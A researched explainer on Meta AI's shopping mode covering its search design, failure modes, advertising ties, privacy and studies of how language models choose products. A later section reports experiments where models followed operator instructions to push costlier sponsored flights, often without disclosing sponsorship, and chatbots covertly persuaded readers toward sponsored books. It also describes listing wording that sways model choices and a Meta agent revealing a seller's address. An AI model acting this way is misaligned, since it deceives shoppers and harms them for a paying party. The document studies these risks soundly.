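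The system must also remember that the desk still has to cost less than $150. Yan and colleagues handled this with a "scratchpad", a running log of the assistant's reasoning, its actions and their results, which the model rereads at each turn.

Ntimane and Cunha (2026), in *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search*, tested how much the earlier conversation helps on QuintoAndar, a large Latin American housing marketplace. They added a language model to its conversational search to reorder the homes it found, using everything the person had said so far. With live users, clicks rose by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%. Visiting a home takes effort, so the rise in visits is good evidence that people found the suggestions more useful. But people looking for a home will probably tolerate a longer conversation than people looking for a desk, so the gain for desks could be smaller.

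### What can go wrong

The most common problem may be listings for items that have already sold. At the rate Meta reported in March, people in the United States and Canada post about 40 new listings every second. Meta built its index to take in new and edited listings in real time, but the index can't reflect a sale until the seller marks it. Someone who sells a desk for cash on Saturday may not update the listing until Monday, and checking the database before then won't reveal the sale. Catalogues have a similar weakness. Meta tells businesses to send stock and price changes in near real time so that buyers don't see wrong prices or order goods that have run out, but this only helps if businesses do it.

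Vague descriptions cause subtler errors. Xi and colleagues found that many Marketplace listings lack detail or contain terms that don't help a search, such as "Obo" (or best offer). If the assistant ranked desks with no listed width last, it would hide many good ones, but if it ranked them normally, some people would go to look at desks that don't fit. The assistant could offer to ask the seller, but the user would have to wait for a reply.

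Photos can also be misleading. Two desks can have nearly the same embedding even if one is 40 inches wide and the other 60, and oak looks like oak-effect laminate. Meta acknowledged in 2020 that Marketplace photos often have uneven lighting or show partly hidden items. If the shopper's photo shows a desk with a lamp and a chair, the system also has to identify which item the person wants.

An invented detail would be the most damaging mistake. When Xi and colleagues used Llama models to improve listings, they wrote strict prompts telling the models to use only the features in the listing and not to infer details like a car's mileage. Yet they also had the models expand title-only listings, which is hard to do without adding something. One wrong detail does little harm among 100 million training examples, but a shopper given a made-up width could drive an hour to see a desk that doesn't fit.

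Checking the answer against the listing would catch some of these errors, but the listing may also be wrong. If Meta AI drafted the listing from a photo and wrongly described the desk as solid oak, and the seller didn't correct it, shopping mode could repeat the error to a buyer as the seller's own description.

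## How does shopping mode connect to Meta's catalogues, creators and advertising?

Advertising brings in about 98% of Meta's revenue, so a shopper may reasonably wonder whether a product appears first because it suits the request or because a shop paid. Meta has not said whether payment affects the results in shopping mode. It uses conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads people see elsewhere in its apps, and it offered no way to opt out when it introduced this policy.

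Shopping mode draws on creators' posts and probably on product catalogues. Meta has also been building affiliate links, a checkout and a new Facebook search tool, but there is no good evidence that any of these is part of shopping mode.

### Catalogues

Shopping mode is likely connected to Meta's catalogues. The evidence comes from the April report from Retail TouchPoints and the catalogue search in Willison's list of tools, not from Meta's announcements.

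A furniture shop may have already uploaded its catalogue to advertise on Instagram. If the assistant draws on the same file, the shop gets a second use out of it. Neither source shows whether the shop has to keep buying advertisements to appear in the assistant's answers. Even if it doesn't have to, Meta could benefit, because a shop that uploads a catalogue to appear there has also done some of the work of setting up an advertising campaign.

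Meta also has a feature called "Show Products", which automatically turns certain Reels and creator advertisements into shoppable displays of products. MediaPost's *Meta Tests Shopping Recommendations In Chatbot Browser* compares the March test with this feature. The two may look similar to a shopper, but MediaPost doesn't report that they share any software or products.

### Creators and brands

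Meta first connected shopping mode to creators by drawing on the accounts users follow, and then let users tag a brand or creator. In April, Meta promised that later versions would include Reels, photos and posts in answers, "with credit back to the content creators". Meta didn't mention payment, so a designer whose photo of a tiny flat leads someone to buy a desk may get credit but no money.

Creators have already objected to a similar product. According to MediaPost, creators felt deceived by "Shop the Look", a feature Meta was testing on Instagram, because it undermined their own choices of what to show. MediaPost thought the March chatbot test would avoid such complaints because it didn't involve creators. Shopping mode launched a month later with creators' posts as one of its main sources, so it could draw the same complaint.

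Some of those posts may be advertising. Brands pay to promote creators' posts through what Meta calls partnership ads. On Meta's April earnings call, Susan Li said that, at the first quarter's pace, these ads would bring in $10 billion a year, more than double the rate a year earlier. If a shopper tags a designer whom a desk maker has paid to recommend its desks, the assistant could show a paid recommendation even if Meta hadn't sold a place in the answer. Meta didn't explain in its May announcement whether the assistant leaves such posts out or marks them as paid.

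### Affiliate links and the new checkout

Meta's affiliate programme on Facebook lets creators tag products from participating retailers in their posts and earn a commission when someone buys. Li said on the April call that Meta had opened the programme to more test partners in March and had also started similar tests on Instagram. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta updates its livestream shopping tools* that by June Meta was adding more companies.

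Just after describing this programme, Li said Meta saw an opportunity to help people discover and buy products in its apps, "particularly as we incorporate AI deeply across our platforms". She was describing an ambition for Meta's apps in general, and didn't directly link the programme to AI or mention shopping mode. If the assistant shows someone a post with a tagged desk and they buy the desk, the creator may or may not earn the commission.

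The checkout is also separate from shopping mode. Meta announced it in March at Shoptalk, a retail conference, about two weeks before shopping mode launched. AI News Hub's *Meta Expands AI Shopping Features Across Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describes a window that opens when someone taps a product, with an AI summary of reviews, brand details, other recommended items and any current offers. People in the test could then pay without leaving the app. The newsletter AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers names Stripe and PayPal as the companies handling payments. In June, MediaPost's *Meta Ad Updates Aim To Boost In-App Shopping Experiences* (2026) reported that Meta was improving its checkout with virtual credit cards.

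In these accounts, buying starts from an advertisement or a product page. Retail Brew nevertheless saw the checkout, the creator tools and shopping mode as parts of one plan to keep people inside Meta's apps from the first idea to the purchase. That reading is plausible, and adding the checkout to the assistant would probably be easy. If a new desk came from the catalogue of a shop that already accepted the checkout, the assistant could show the same payment button. The button would not help someone who collects a neighbour's desk and pays in cash.

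### Facebook's AI Mode

On 15 June 2026 Meta added another way to ask for recommendations, a Facebook search tool called AI Mode, which is unrelated to Google's conversational search of the same name. Ramesh (2026), in *Meta adds new AI search tool on Facebook*, reported that Meta's tool answers questions by searching public posts. Bonk (2026), in *Facebook's new AI tools offer more of the same*, called it "yet another chatbot you can ask for restaurant recommendations".

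According to Digital Applied (2026), Facebook users can switch between ordinary search and AI Mode, which writes an answer from public posts, Group discussions and Reels and then takes follow-up questions. AI Mode runs on Muse Spark and can recommend Marketplace products. Digital Applied is a company blog, so its account of the Marketplace recommendations needs confirmation from Meta.

If that account is right, the two products overlap. Someone could ask AI Mode which desks hold up well, read what members of a furniture group think, and then see a desk for sale nearby. Shopping mode is for people who already want to buy something, and it adds products from the web. Both products use Muse Spark, but that model now runs the assistant throughout Meta's apps, so sharing it isn't evidence that AI Mode uses shopping mode's search or ranking.

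### How Meta could earn from shopping mode

Meta could make money from shopping mode by using conversations to target ads, without changing the answers. A person who asks for a desk under $150 for a small flat has told Meta what they want, what they can afford and perhaps that they have just moved. A company selling office chairs can then pay Meta to reach that person on Instagram the next day. Meta's policy already allows this use of conversations.

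Better knowledge of users can be worth a lot to Meta. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li described new models that analyse how people interact with both advertisements and ordinary posts. Together with other improvements to the advertising system, these models raised clicks on advertisements by 8.3% on Facebook and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%. She didn't say whether conversations with Meta AI contributed to these gains. But advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion in revenue that quarter, so even a small improvement from shopping conversations could matter more than a new fee.

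Selling places in the answers would be a bigger change. *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Meta told Fortune in October 2025, six months before shopping mode launched, that ads would not appear inside chatbot conversations. At launch, The Keyword noted that Meta had not disclosed whether the recommendations were organic, paid or both.

Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Meta's revised privacy policy covers personalised advertisements in "AI at Meta", the company's name for its generative AI features. This leaves room for advertisements in the assistant, but it is weak evidence that Meta shows them there, and none of these sources reports a paid result in shopping mode. Meta has still made no firm promise that the mode's results are free of paid placement.

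Commissions would give Meta a direct interest in what people buy. If it took 5% of sales made through shops, for example, it would earn $9 from a new $180 desk and nothing from a used desk that a neighbour sold for $70 in cash. Meta could avoid favouring the new desk by keeping the fee out of the ranking, but outsiders would need to test whether it had done so.

Meta's executives have talked about commissions mainly for agents. On a call in April, Li said of an agent for consumers, "You can imagine commission structures or a premium offering." Zuckerberg said on the same call that Meta usually gets a product to billions of people before making money from it. In July he said he expected more of Meta's AI products to work like its advertising system, in which businesses pay only when they get results. He was talking mostly about agents that businesses use to deal with customers, but for a shop,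 paying only when the assistant produces a sale would be much like paying a commission.

By October, Zuckerberg seemed less willing to wait. *Meta's Muse AI* (Sunny K S) reported that he wanted to make money from the Muse agent sooner, through transaction fees and subscriptions. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reported that he expected the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps.

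Shopping is one way the agent could earn Meta more per person than its apps do. More than a quarter of the agent's weekly users shopped with it, and their average purchase was above $200, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*. If Meta charged a hypothetical 5% fee, someone who made two $200 purchases in a quarter would bring in $20. That is slightly more than Meta's revenue from July to September for each person who used its apps daily, which was about $18. However, the agent launched in the United States and Canada, where Meta probably earns far more than $18 per person. To earn more than the apps there, the agent would need a higher fee, more purchases or paying subscribers.

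Subscriptions are the one new source of income that Meta has already introduced. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta will charge for access to advanced AI features*, reported the plans at the start of July. Later that month, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had launched Meta One, a subscription with extra tools and AI features across its apps. A subscription has an advantage for shoppers because Meta would earn the same fee whichever product they chose. But Meta would still have an incentive to favour advertisers unless it stopped earning from advertising to those subscribers.

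Meta's overall results don't show whether shopping mode makes money. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, gives these figures for the whole company:

| Period in 2026 | Meta's figure | Analysts' expectation |
|---|---|---|
| July to September | $64.60 billion, reported | $63.34 billion |
| October to December | $73 billion to $76 billion, forecast | $73.65 billion |

Only the $64.60 billion is money Meta has earned. It beat the analysts' estimate by about 2%, but it includes everything from Instagram advertisements to glasses, so it would be a mistake to credit the shopping tools for the difference.

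### What Meta learns from a shopping conversation

In the March test, the assistant used the person's location and a gender it apparently guessed from their name, but it may have used more than that. MediaPost reported that, according to a Meta spokesperson, the recommendations were based on whatever the chatbot had collected about the user's identity. Meta AI now uses the gender in the user's profile, which is less likely to be wrong than a guess, but it is unclear whether the assistant still guesses when the profile has no gender.

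A conversation gives Meta much more than a location and a gender. According to Naidu, the revised privacy policy covers people's prompts, the responses they receive, the actions they request, the feedback they give and what they tell the AI about other people. If a woman shopping for her sister's birthday mentions that her sister took up running after a divorce, Meta may learn about the sister, even if the sister has never used the assistant.

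Meta can share information from these conversations with partners whose services connect to its products. It can also use the information to personalise the advertisements that its Audience Network places in other companies' apps. Naidu found that the new policy no longer explains in detail what Meta uses to choose advertisements. This makes it harder for someone who sees an advertisement for a desk lamp to tell whether their chat about desks prompted it.

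### The December 2025 policy

Meta (2025) began notifying users on 7 October 2025 that it would use their conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertisements. The change took effect on 16 December and covers spoken as well as typed conversations. Meta's example was someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots. Shopping mode didn't exist yet, but the policy covers interactions with Meta AI in general, so it should apply to shopping conversations.

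Meta wrote that the change would apply in "most regions". Hersey and Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads* that Meta was initially leaving out the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea, but hoped to extend the policy everywhere. The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot* lists the same exceptions. Shopping mode launched first in the United States, where the policy was already in force.

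Some subjects are off limits for advertising. Meta promised not to show people advertisements based on conversations about their:

- religious views or philosophical beliefs
- political views
- sexual orientation
- health
- racial or ethnic origin
- trade union membership

The promise mentions only advertisements, so it doesn't clearly stop Meta from using these subjects to recommend posts or groups. Shopping also makes it hard to decide which conversations are about these subjects. Someone who asks for a prayer mat may reveal their religion without discussing it, and someone who asks for a shower chair may reveal a disability. Meta didn't explain whether it would treat the request for a prayer mat as a conversation about religion or as an interest in home furnishings.

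### What a shopper can control

People in the regions covered by the policy couldn't opt out when Meta introduced it. Roytburg reported that their only option was not to use Meta AI. Meta pointed to its Ads Preferences and feed controls, which let people adjust the advertisements and posts they see. Someone could use these to see fewer furniture advertisements, but Meta could still use their conversations to choose the other advertisements they see. Meta also told Fortune that people can "reset or correct an AI" in their settings.

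People have some control over which accounts Meta combines through Accounts Center, the setting that links their Facebook, Instagram and other Meta accounts. Meta says it won't use someone's conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp to personalise what they see on their other accounts if they haven't added their WhatsApp account to Accounts Center.

Incognito Mode, which Meta introduced in the second quarter of 2026, offers stronger protection on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. Zuckerberg told investors in July that even Meta can't see these conversations. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* explains that Meta processes them in a secure environment it can't access. For ordinary use, Axios notes that Meta's privacy policy allows it to use shared data, including data from connected business Google accounts, to train AI and target advertisements.

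If Incognito Mode works as Meta describes, a private conversation about desks shouldn't lead to desk advertisements, but it is unclear whether Shopping is available in that mode. A search for local desks has to send at least the item and a rough location to Marketplace, so Meta would need to separate that search from the person's identity. The protection may also end when the shopper opens a listing, because Meta uses people's activity on Marketplace to rank what they see there. For now, someone who wants to avoid the advertisements could ask for advice on desks in Incognito Mode and then search elsewhere.

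### Do shoppers benefit?

Meta argues that knowing more about people makes its recommendations more useful. Christy Harris, who manages privacy and data policy at Meta, gave the example of someone who plans a family holiday with Meta AI and then sees family travel videos and hotel advertisements. She also said that people already assumed Meta used their conversations this way, and that the company wanted to be open about it before starting.

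The argument for personalisation is strongest for the answers themselves. The assistant needs a shopper's location to find a desk they could collect, and it can leave out large desks if it has stored that their flat is small. Li's remark in January that people engaged more with personalised responses offers some support, although people can engage more without making better purchases. Meta could personalise answers in this way without passing the conversation to its advertising system, so the benefits of personalised answers do little to justify personalised advertisements.

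Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Fortune that people confide in chatbots because of an "illusion of privacy", when they are giving their information to a company. She worried that a chatbot might start nudging people to disclose things that would make them easier to target, and that advertising would give Meta a stronger reason to keep them talking. Naidu adds that researchers are concerned that companies exploit people's vulnerabilities and that users lack control over their data.

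Bender was describing a risk and offered no evidence that Meta AI was already nudging people this way. Such nudging would be hard to detect in a shopping conversation, because a good assistant should ask about the shopper's budget, the size of the room and who will use the desk, and the answers would also help Meta sell advertisements. Researchers could test whether the assistant asks more than it needs to by comparing its questions in ordinary chats with those in Incognito Mode, if Shopping works there, and checking whether the extra answers lead to better desk recommendations.

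## How good and how impartial are an AI assistant's product choices?

In tests, AI models tend to prefer cheaper, better-rated products and keep to a stated budget. But a product's position on the page, a badge or an instruction from the company running the assistant can also change what they choose. No one seems to have published an independent test of Meta AI's shopping mode. The existing experiments used neither shopping mode nor Muse Spark, so they show which faults to look for in shopping mode but not how often they occur.

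### Tests of real assistants

CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* comes closest to a test of Meta AI. In October 2024 CHOICE, an Australian consumer group with its own laboratory, asked Meta AI and ChatGPT for five good products in each of several household categories and compared the suggestions with its own test results. Meta AI suggested a bassinet and a portable cot that CHOICE had found could pose a suffocation risk because parts of the mattress weren't firm enough. Both companies selling them disputed this, citing other laboratories' results.

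When CHOICE asked Meta AI how it had chosen, it indicated that it relied solely on retailers' websites. A chatbot's account of its own sources is weak evidence, but relying on retailers would explain the mistake, since a shop has little reason to mention a failed test. CHOICE published only the most dubious suggestions, so its article doesn't give an error rate, and Meta has since replaced the model. Relying on sellers' information could still be a problem, because product catalogues also come from sellers.

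A much larger audit from September 2026, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* by Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above some search results. The researchers took 117 product questions that real people had typed into chatbots and asked each system every question three times, usually a couple of hours apart. They measured agreement between two answers by dividing the number of products in both by the number of different products across the two. The average was 0.178 for ChatGPT, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for AI Overviews. At ChatGPT's average, two answers that each name five products share only one or two. The true agreement is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

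Two different lists can be equally good, so this variation doesn't prove the advice is bad. But it is a reason for shoppers to distrust confident wording such as "my pick", which doesn't show that the same question might produce a different pick later. ChatGPT stated a personal preference like this in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

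The audit also shows how to test shopping mode. Researchers often test a model through its API, the connection for software developers, because it is easier to use than the app. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to ChatGPT both ways, the two answers had on average only 12% of their cited websites in common. Someone testing Meta AI should therefore use the app or meta.ai and repeat each request. They would also need several accounts in different places, because Meta AI personalises its answers. The audit used logged-out sessions and left out questions that mentioned a location, so it can't show how well an assistant finds a desk nearby.

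### What changes a model's choice?

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out why a model picks one product over another. Each page had eight real Amazon listings from one category, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers showed a model a screenshot and told it to buy one product for a typical person. They made 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because the changes were random, they could work out how each one affected the model's choice.

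The researchers gave each product a score, U, that adds up the effects of its position, price, rating and so on. The chance that the model chooses a product is exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) for all eight products. Anything that adds b to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(b). With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the shop's "Overall Pick" label added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. The label would raise a product's chance from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9).

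The table shows how three changes affect a product that each model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position had a large effect too. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, but about five times as often if it were in the middle of the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less affected by the row. The models also favoured different columns, so no single layout would be fair to sellers across all three.

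Neither telling a model to ignore position nor replacing the screenshot with a plain list of product data removed the effect. The plain-list result matters more for Meta because shopping mode probably gets its products as data from a search tool. If Muse Spark has a similar bias, the order in which the search tool returns desks could affect which ones the assistant recommends, even if the model is supposed to make its own comparison.

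The researchers also tested the models on choices with one right answer. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes. The newest models made almost no errors when the researchers gave them a budget, a colour or a brand, which is encouraging for a shopper who asks for a desk under $150.

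These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may choose better, or just differently. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Muse Spark's September update could have had a similar effect.

Choosing "Thinking" in Meta AI might remove one bias and leave another. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six leading models from three providers remained highly susceptible to nudges, such as preselected options, when operating software on a screen. Reasoning changed which nudges worked, but resistance to preselected options appeared mainly in the larger models when they reasoned.

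Sellers can also influence a model by how they word a listing. In the mock shop, a second AI rewrote one product's description without inventing features, and the product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a few raised the share by more than 20 points. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that one kind of added claim cut models' accuracy in a shopping task by 18.5 to 24.5%.

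In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the same influence in money. They took two matched products, added a sentence to one listing and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With each of six kinds of wording, the model chose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset the wording ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a model would be as likely to choose an $85 desk with the added sentence as a matching $70 desk without it.

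That study included two of Meta's older Llama models. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, had choices that depended so heavily on which product came first that Buecheler and colleagues left it out of their comparisons between models. Muse Spark is a different and much more capable model, so this result doesn't show that it has the same fault, but it is a reason to test for it.

### First offers and long lists

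An agent that contacts sellers also has to decide when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulation built mainly at Microsoft. AI agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' AI agents, received offers and paid. The simulation had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses at a time, all invented.

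The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. If a suitable desk is worth $150 to someone, buying one for $100 scores 50. Buying a $60 desk that is too wide scores −60, because the person has paid for something they can't use.

When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. They scored lower when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered scores further. Increasing the list from three results to 100 reduced the total score by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. This suggests that Meta's shopping mode needs a good search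 engine as much as a good model, and that a short list of well-chosen desks may lead to better advice than a long one.

The models also accepted offers too quickly, taking the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Even GPT-4.1, which did so least often, accepted the first contractor's offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell.

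In the simulation, GPT-4.1 chose about equally among three identical businesses regardless of their position in the search results, although it had strongly favoured the first column in the mock shop. A likely reason is that agents in the simulation could ask questions before choosing, while those in the shop had to pick from a single page. A bias found in one design may therefore be absent in another, so Meta would have to test its own design.

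Shopping mode presents options and lets the person choose, so accepting an offer too quickly is more of a concern for Meta's separate agent. If someone asked an agent to message five people selling desks, it might choose a seller who replied within a minute over one who had a better desk but was at work until six.

### When a company pays for the recommendation

A company that runs an assistant can also deliberately steer its recommendations. There is no evidence that Meta does this in shopping mode, but experiments show that models are easy to steer. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants, with background instructions that mentioned sponsoring airlines. Most recommended the sponsored flight even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative.

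Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on two of the original models and ten others that anyone can download. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the unsponsored one $500 to $700, on similar schedules. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models averaged 53%. In another version, the customer asked to book the cheaper airline. When the models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly about 70% of the time.

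The exact rates are less certain than the overall pattern. The team first measured a sponsored rate of 4.7% because the grading model ran out of room to reply. After they fixed this, GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored flight much less often than in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had since changed the model.

The mock shop and the flight tests presented sponsorship differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the mock shop, the "Sponsored" label was part of a listing, so models could treat it as a fact about the seller, and it made them slightly less likely to choose the product. In the flight tests, the sponsorship appeared in the instructions from the company running the assistant, and models learn to follow those instructions. A model that is less likely to choose products labeled as sponsored on a web page may still promote its operator's sponsors.

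Maier and colleagues also found that when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the downloadable models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. A shopper could do the same by asking Meta AI for a table of price, width, condition and distance before asking which desk to buy. This worked in the experiment because the model had details of both flights, but Meta AI can't include the cheapest desk in the table if a ranking system has already dropped it.

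People find this kind of steering hard to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choices would be sponsored 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The last column gives the average share of those guesses that were right, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

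| How people met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot's arguments had a much larger effect than putting a sponsored book first in the chat, which made little difference. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels could have been due to chance. If Meta ever sold places in shopping mode, a "Sponsored" label might therefore do little to help shoppers as long as the assistant could also argue for the product.

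Participants in the study didn't seem to lose much. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those persuaded by the chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% more of them took the money. But Salvi and colleagues had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse or more expensive than the rest. Someone persuaded to buy a flight at twice the price would lose far more. Desks may also be harder to push than novels, because a buyer can check a desk's price and width.

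Refusing to let an assistant pay doesn't prevent this kind of influence. In the book experiment, every participant made the final choice themselves.

### Why used goods are harder to judge

A neighbour's desk has no star rating, reviews or "Overall Pick" label, so it lacks most of the information these models relied on. The mock shop's formula can't give it a score, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of reviews, and zero has no logarithm. A model that has learned to value reviews might choose a new desk with 2,000 of them over a better used desk with none. Or it might ignore reviews when only some products have them. None of these experiments tested a mixture of new and used goods, which is what shopping mode offers.

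A seller's rating helps, but it doesn't describe the item's condition. An honest seller with perfect ratings may not have noticed that a desk drawer sticks. "Good condition" can mean unused to one seller and scratched at the back to another, and a photo won't show that a desk wobbles. The assistant can't resolve this from the listing, but it could suggest a question for the seller. Some Marketplace features already do this, according to Notebookcheck.

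A recommendation system also has fewer chances to learn from used goods. If a shop sells 1,000 identical desks and 80 customers return them, the system can stop recommending that desk. A used desk sells once, so a complaint comes too late to help anyone else decide about it. Meta can learn which sellers and which kinds of goods lead to complaints, but many people sell only a few things and have little sales history.

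### Why a scam could rank well

In a common scam, someone advertises a desk that doesn't exist, asks for a deposit to hold it and disappears. The low price that attracts buyers can also make a model more likely to choose a listing. Based on estimates from the mock shop, halving the price of a product with a 10% chance of selection would raise that chance to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and to about 34% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This assumes that price has the same effect at such a big discount. A sensible model might instead treat such a low price as a warning sign, but none of these experiments tested that.

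Other parts of a fake listing can also be unusually good. A scammer can copy a shop's photos and make up any width for a desk that an honest seller may not have measured. The fake desk then passes the price and size filters and closely matches the picture the shopper uploaded. If the system also counts clicks and messages as signs of a good result, everyone who asks about the desk raises its ranking.

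Even if fraud is rare overall, it can be common among the top results. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people are advertising desks that normally cost about $100, and 20 of the listings are fake. Fifteen of the fakes are priced under $40, and so are 30 genuine desks whose owners are moving and want to sell quickly. Only 2% of all the listings are fake, but a third of the 45 cheapest are. A search that sorts by lowest price would show those 45 first.

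Hiding all 45 would stop most of the fraud, but would also hide 30 real bargains, some of them from people who badly need the desk gone. It would be better to use a low price as a reason for further checks. Suppose 12 of the 15 cheap fakes come from accounts less than a month old, along with three of the genuine desks. Removing those 15 listings leaves 30 cheap desks, of which three are fake. The risk falls from one in three to one in ten, at the cost of three honest sellers. Scammers can get around this by taking over old accounts, so the system would need other checks too:

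- whether the same photos appear in a shop's catalogue or in another seller's listing
- whether one account is offering the same desk in several cities
- whether the seller asks for a deposit or wants to move the conversation to another app

The ranking should also stop favoring lower prices below a certain point. If it treated every desk listed for less than half the usual price as costing exactly half, a scammer couldn't move a listing up by cutting its price from $50 to $20.

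Meta has the data for most of these checks and shows some of it to buyers. In March 2026, Meta announced that Meta AI would summarise a seller's listing history, the types of items they sell and their rating at the top of their Marketplace profile to build trust. Value Added Resource's *Meta Launches AI Listing Tools for Facebook Marketplace* adds that buyers can see how long the seller has been on Facebook and how many friends they have. This would help buyers who check the profile spot a week-old account. It isn't clear whether shopping mode shows the summary beside listings or uses the same information to rank them. First-time sellers also have no rating, so buyers can't use it to judge whether they are honest.

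A desk buyer's most effective protection is to refuse to pay a deposit and pay only after inspecting the desk in person, which doesn't require AI. But meeting strangers has risks for both buyers and sellers. Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address*, reported that Meta's Muse agent gave out a seller's pickup address and a buyer turned up unexpectedly.

### When to rely on the suggestions

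The strongest argument for shopping mode is that it can show people things they wouldn't have looked for. Someone who wants a new desk may go to a shop's website and pay $180, without knowing that a neighbour is selling a suitable one for $70. Searching shops and Marketplace together could save them money and keep a usable desk out of the rubbish. No one has measured how often this happens, and the benefit depends on used desks appearing high enough in the results for people to notice them.

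Using a chatbot also saves effort. In the book experiment, people who used one were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page. But they were no more confident that they had chosen the right book, so their satisfaction isn't evidence that they chose better.

How much a buyer can rely on the assistant depends on what they can check themselves. Someone shopping for a desk can set a fixed budget and width, ask for the results in a table, repeat the search to see what changes, and then inspect the desk in person. A bad suggestion wastes an afternoon. Most parents can't tell by looking whether a cot mattress is firm enough, and a used cot may come without its label or instructions. They would do better to start with laboratory test results and use the assistant only to find sellers of a model that passed.

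## Does putting Marketplace inside the assistant raise competition problems?

Putting Marketplace inside the assistant could raise competition problems. In 2024 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Meta €797.72 million over Marketplace, partly because Facebook users got the service whether they wanted it or not. Shopping mode puts Marketplace into another of Meta's products. But it also shows goods from the rest of the web, and no competition authority appears to have examined it. Its fairness to other second-hand sites depends mostly on whether they appear and how Meta orders the results, and Meta hasn't explained either.

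### Tying and self-preferencing

Tying means making people take one product to get another. Suppose the only bakery in a town won't sell bread without a jar of its own jam. Other jam makers will lose sales even if their jam is better, because few people want a second jar.

Self-preferencing means that a company gives its own product a better position than competing ones, such as the top of online results. Customers can still choose a competing product, but the company will probably sell more of its own. The best-known EU case is Google Shopping, which concerned how Google displayed its own price-comparison service in its search results.

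Neither practice is always illegal. EU law allows a company to dominate a market but forbids it from using that power to restrict competition in that market or another.

For shopping mode, the tying question is whether people can use Meta's products without being shown Marketplace. The self-preferencing question is whether a used desk on Marketplace ranks above an equally good one listed nearby on another site. Ranking may matter even more in an assistant than on a search page, because the assistant may recommend only a few desks and because the order in which a model receives products can change which one it picks.

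### The 2024 decision

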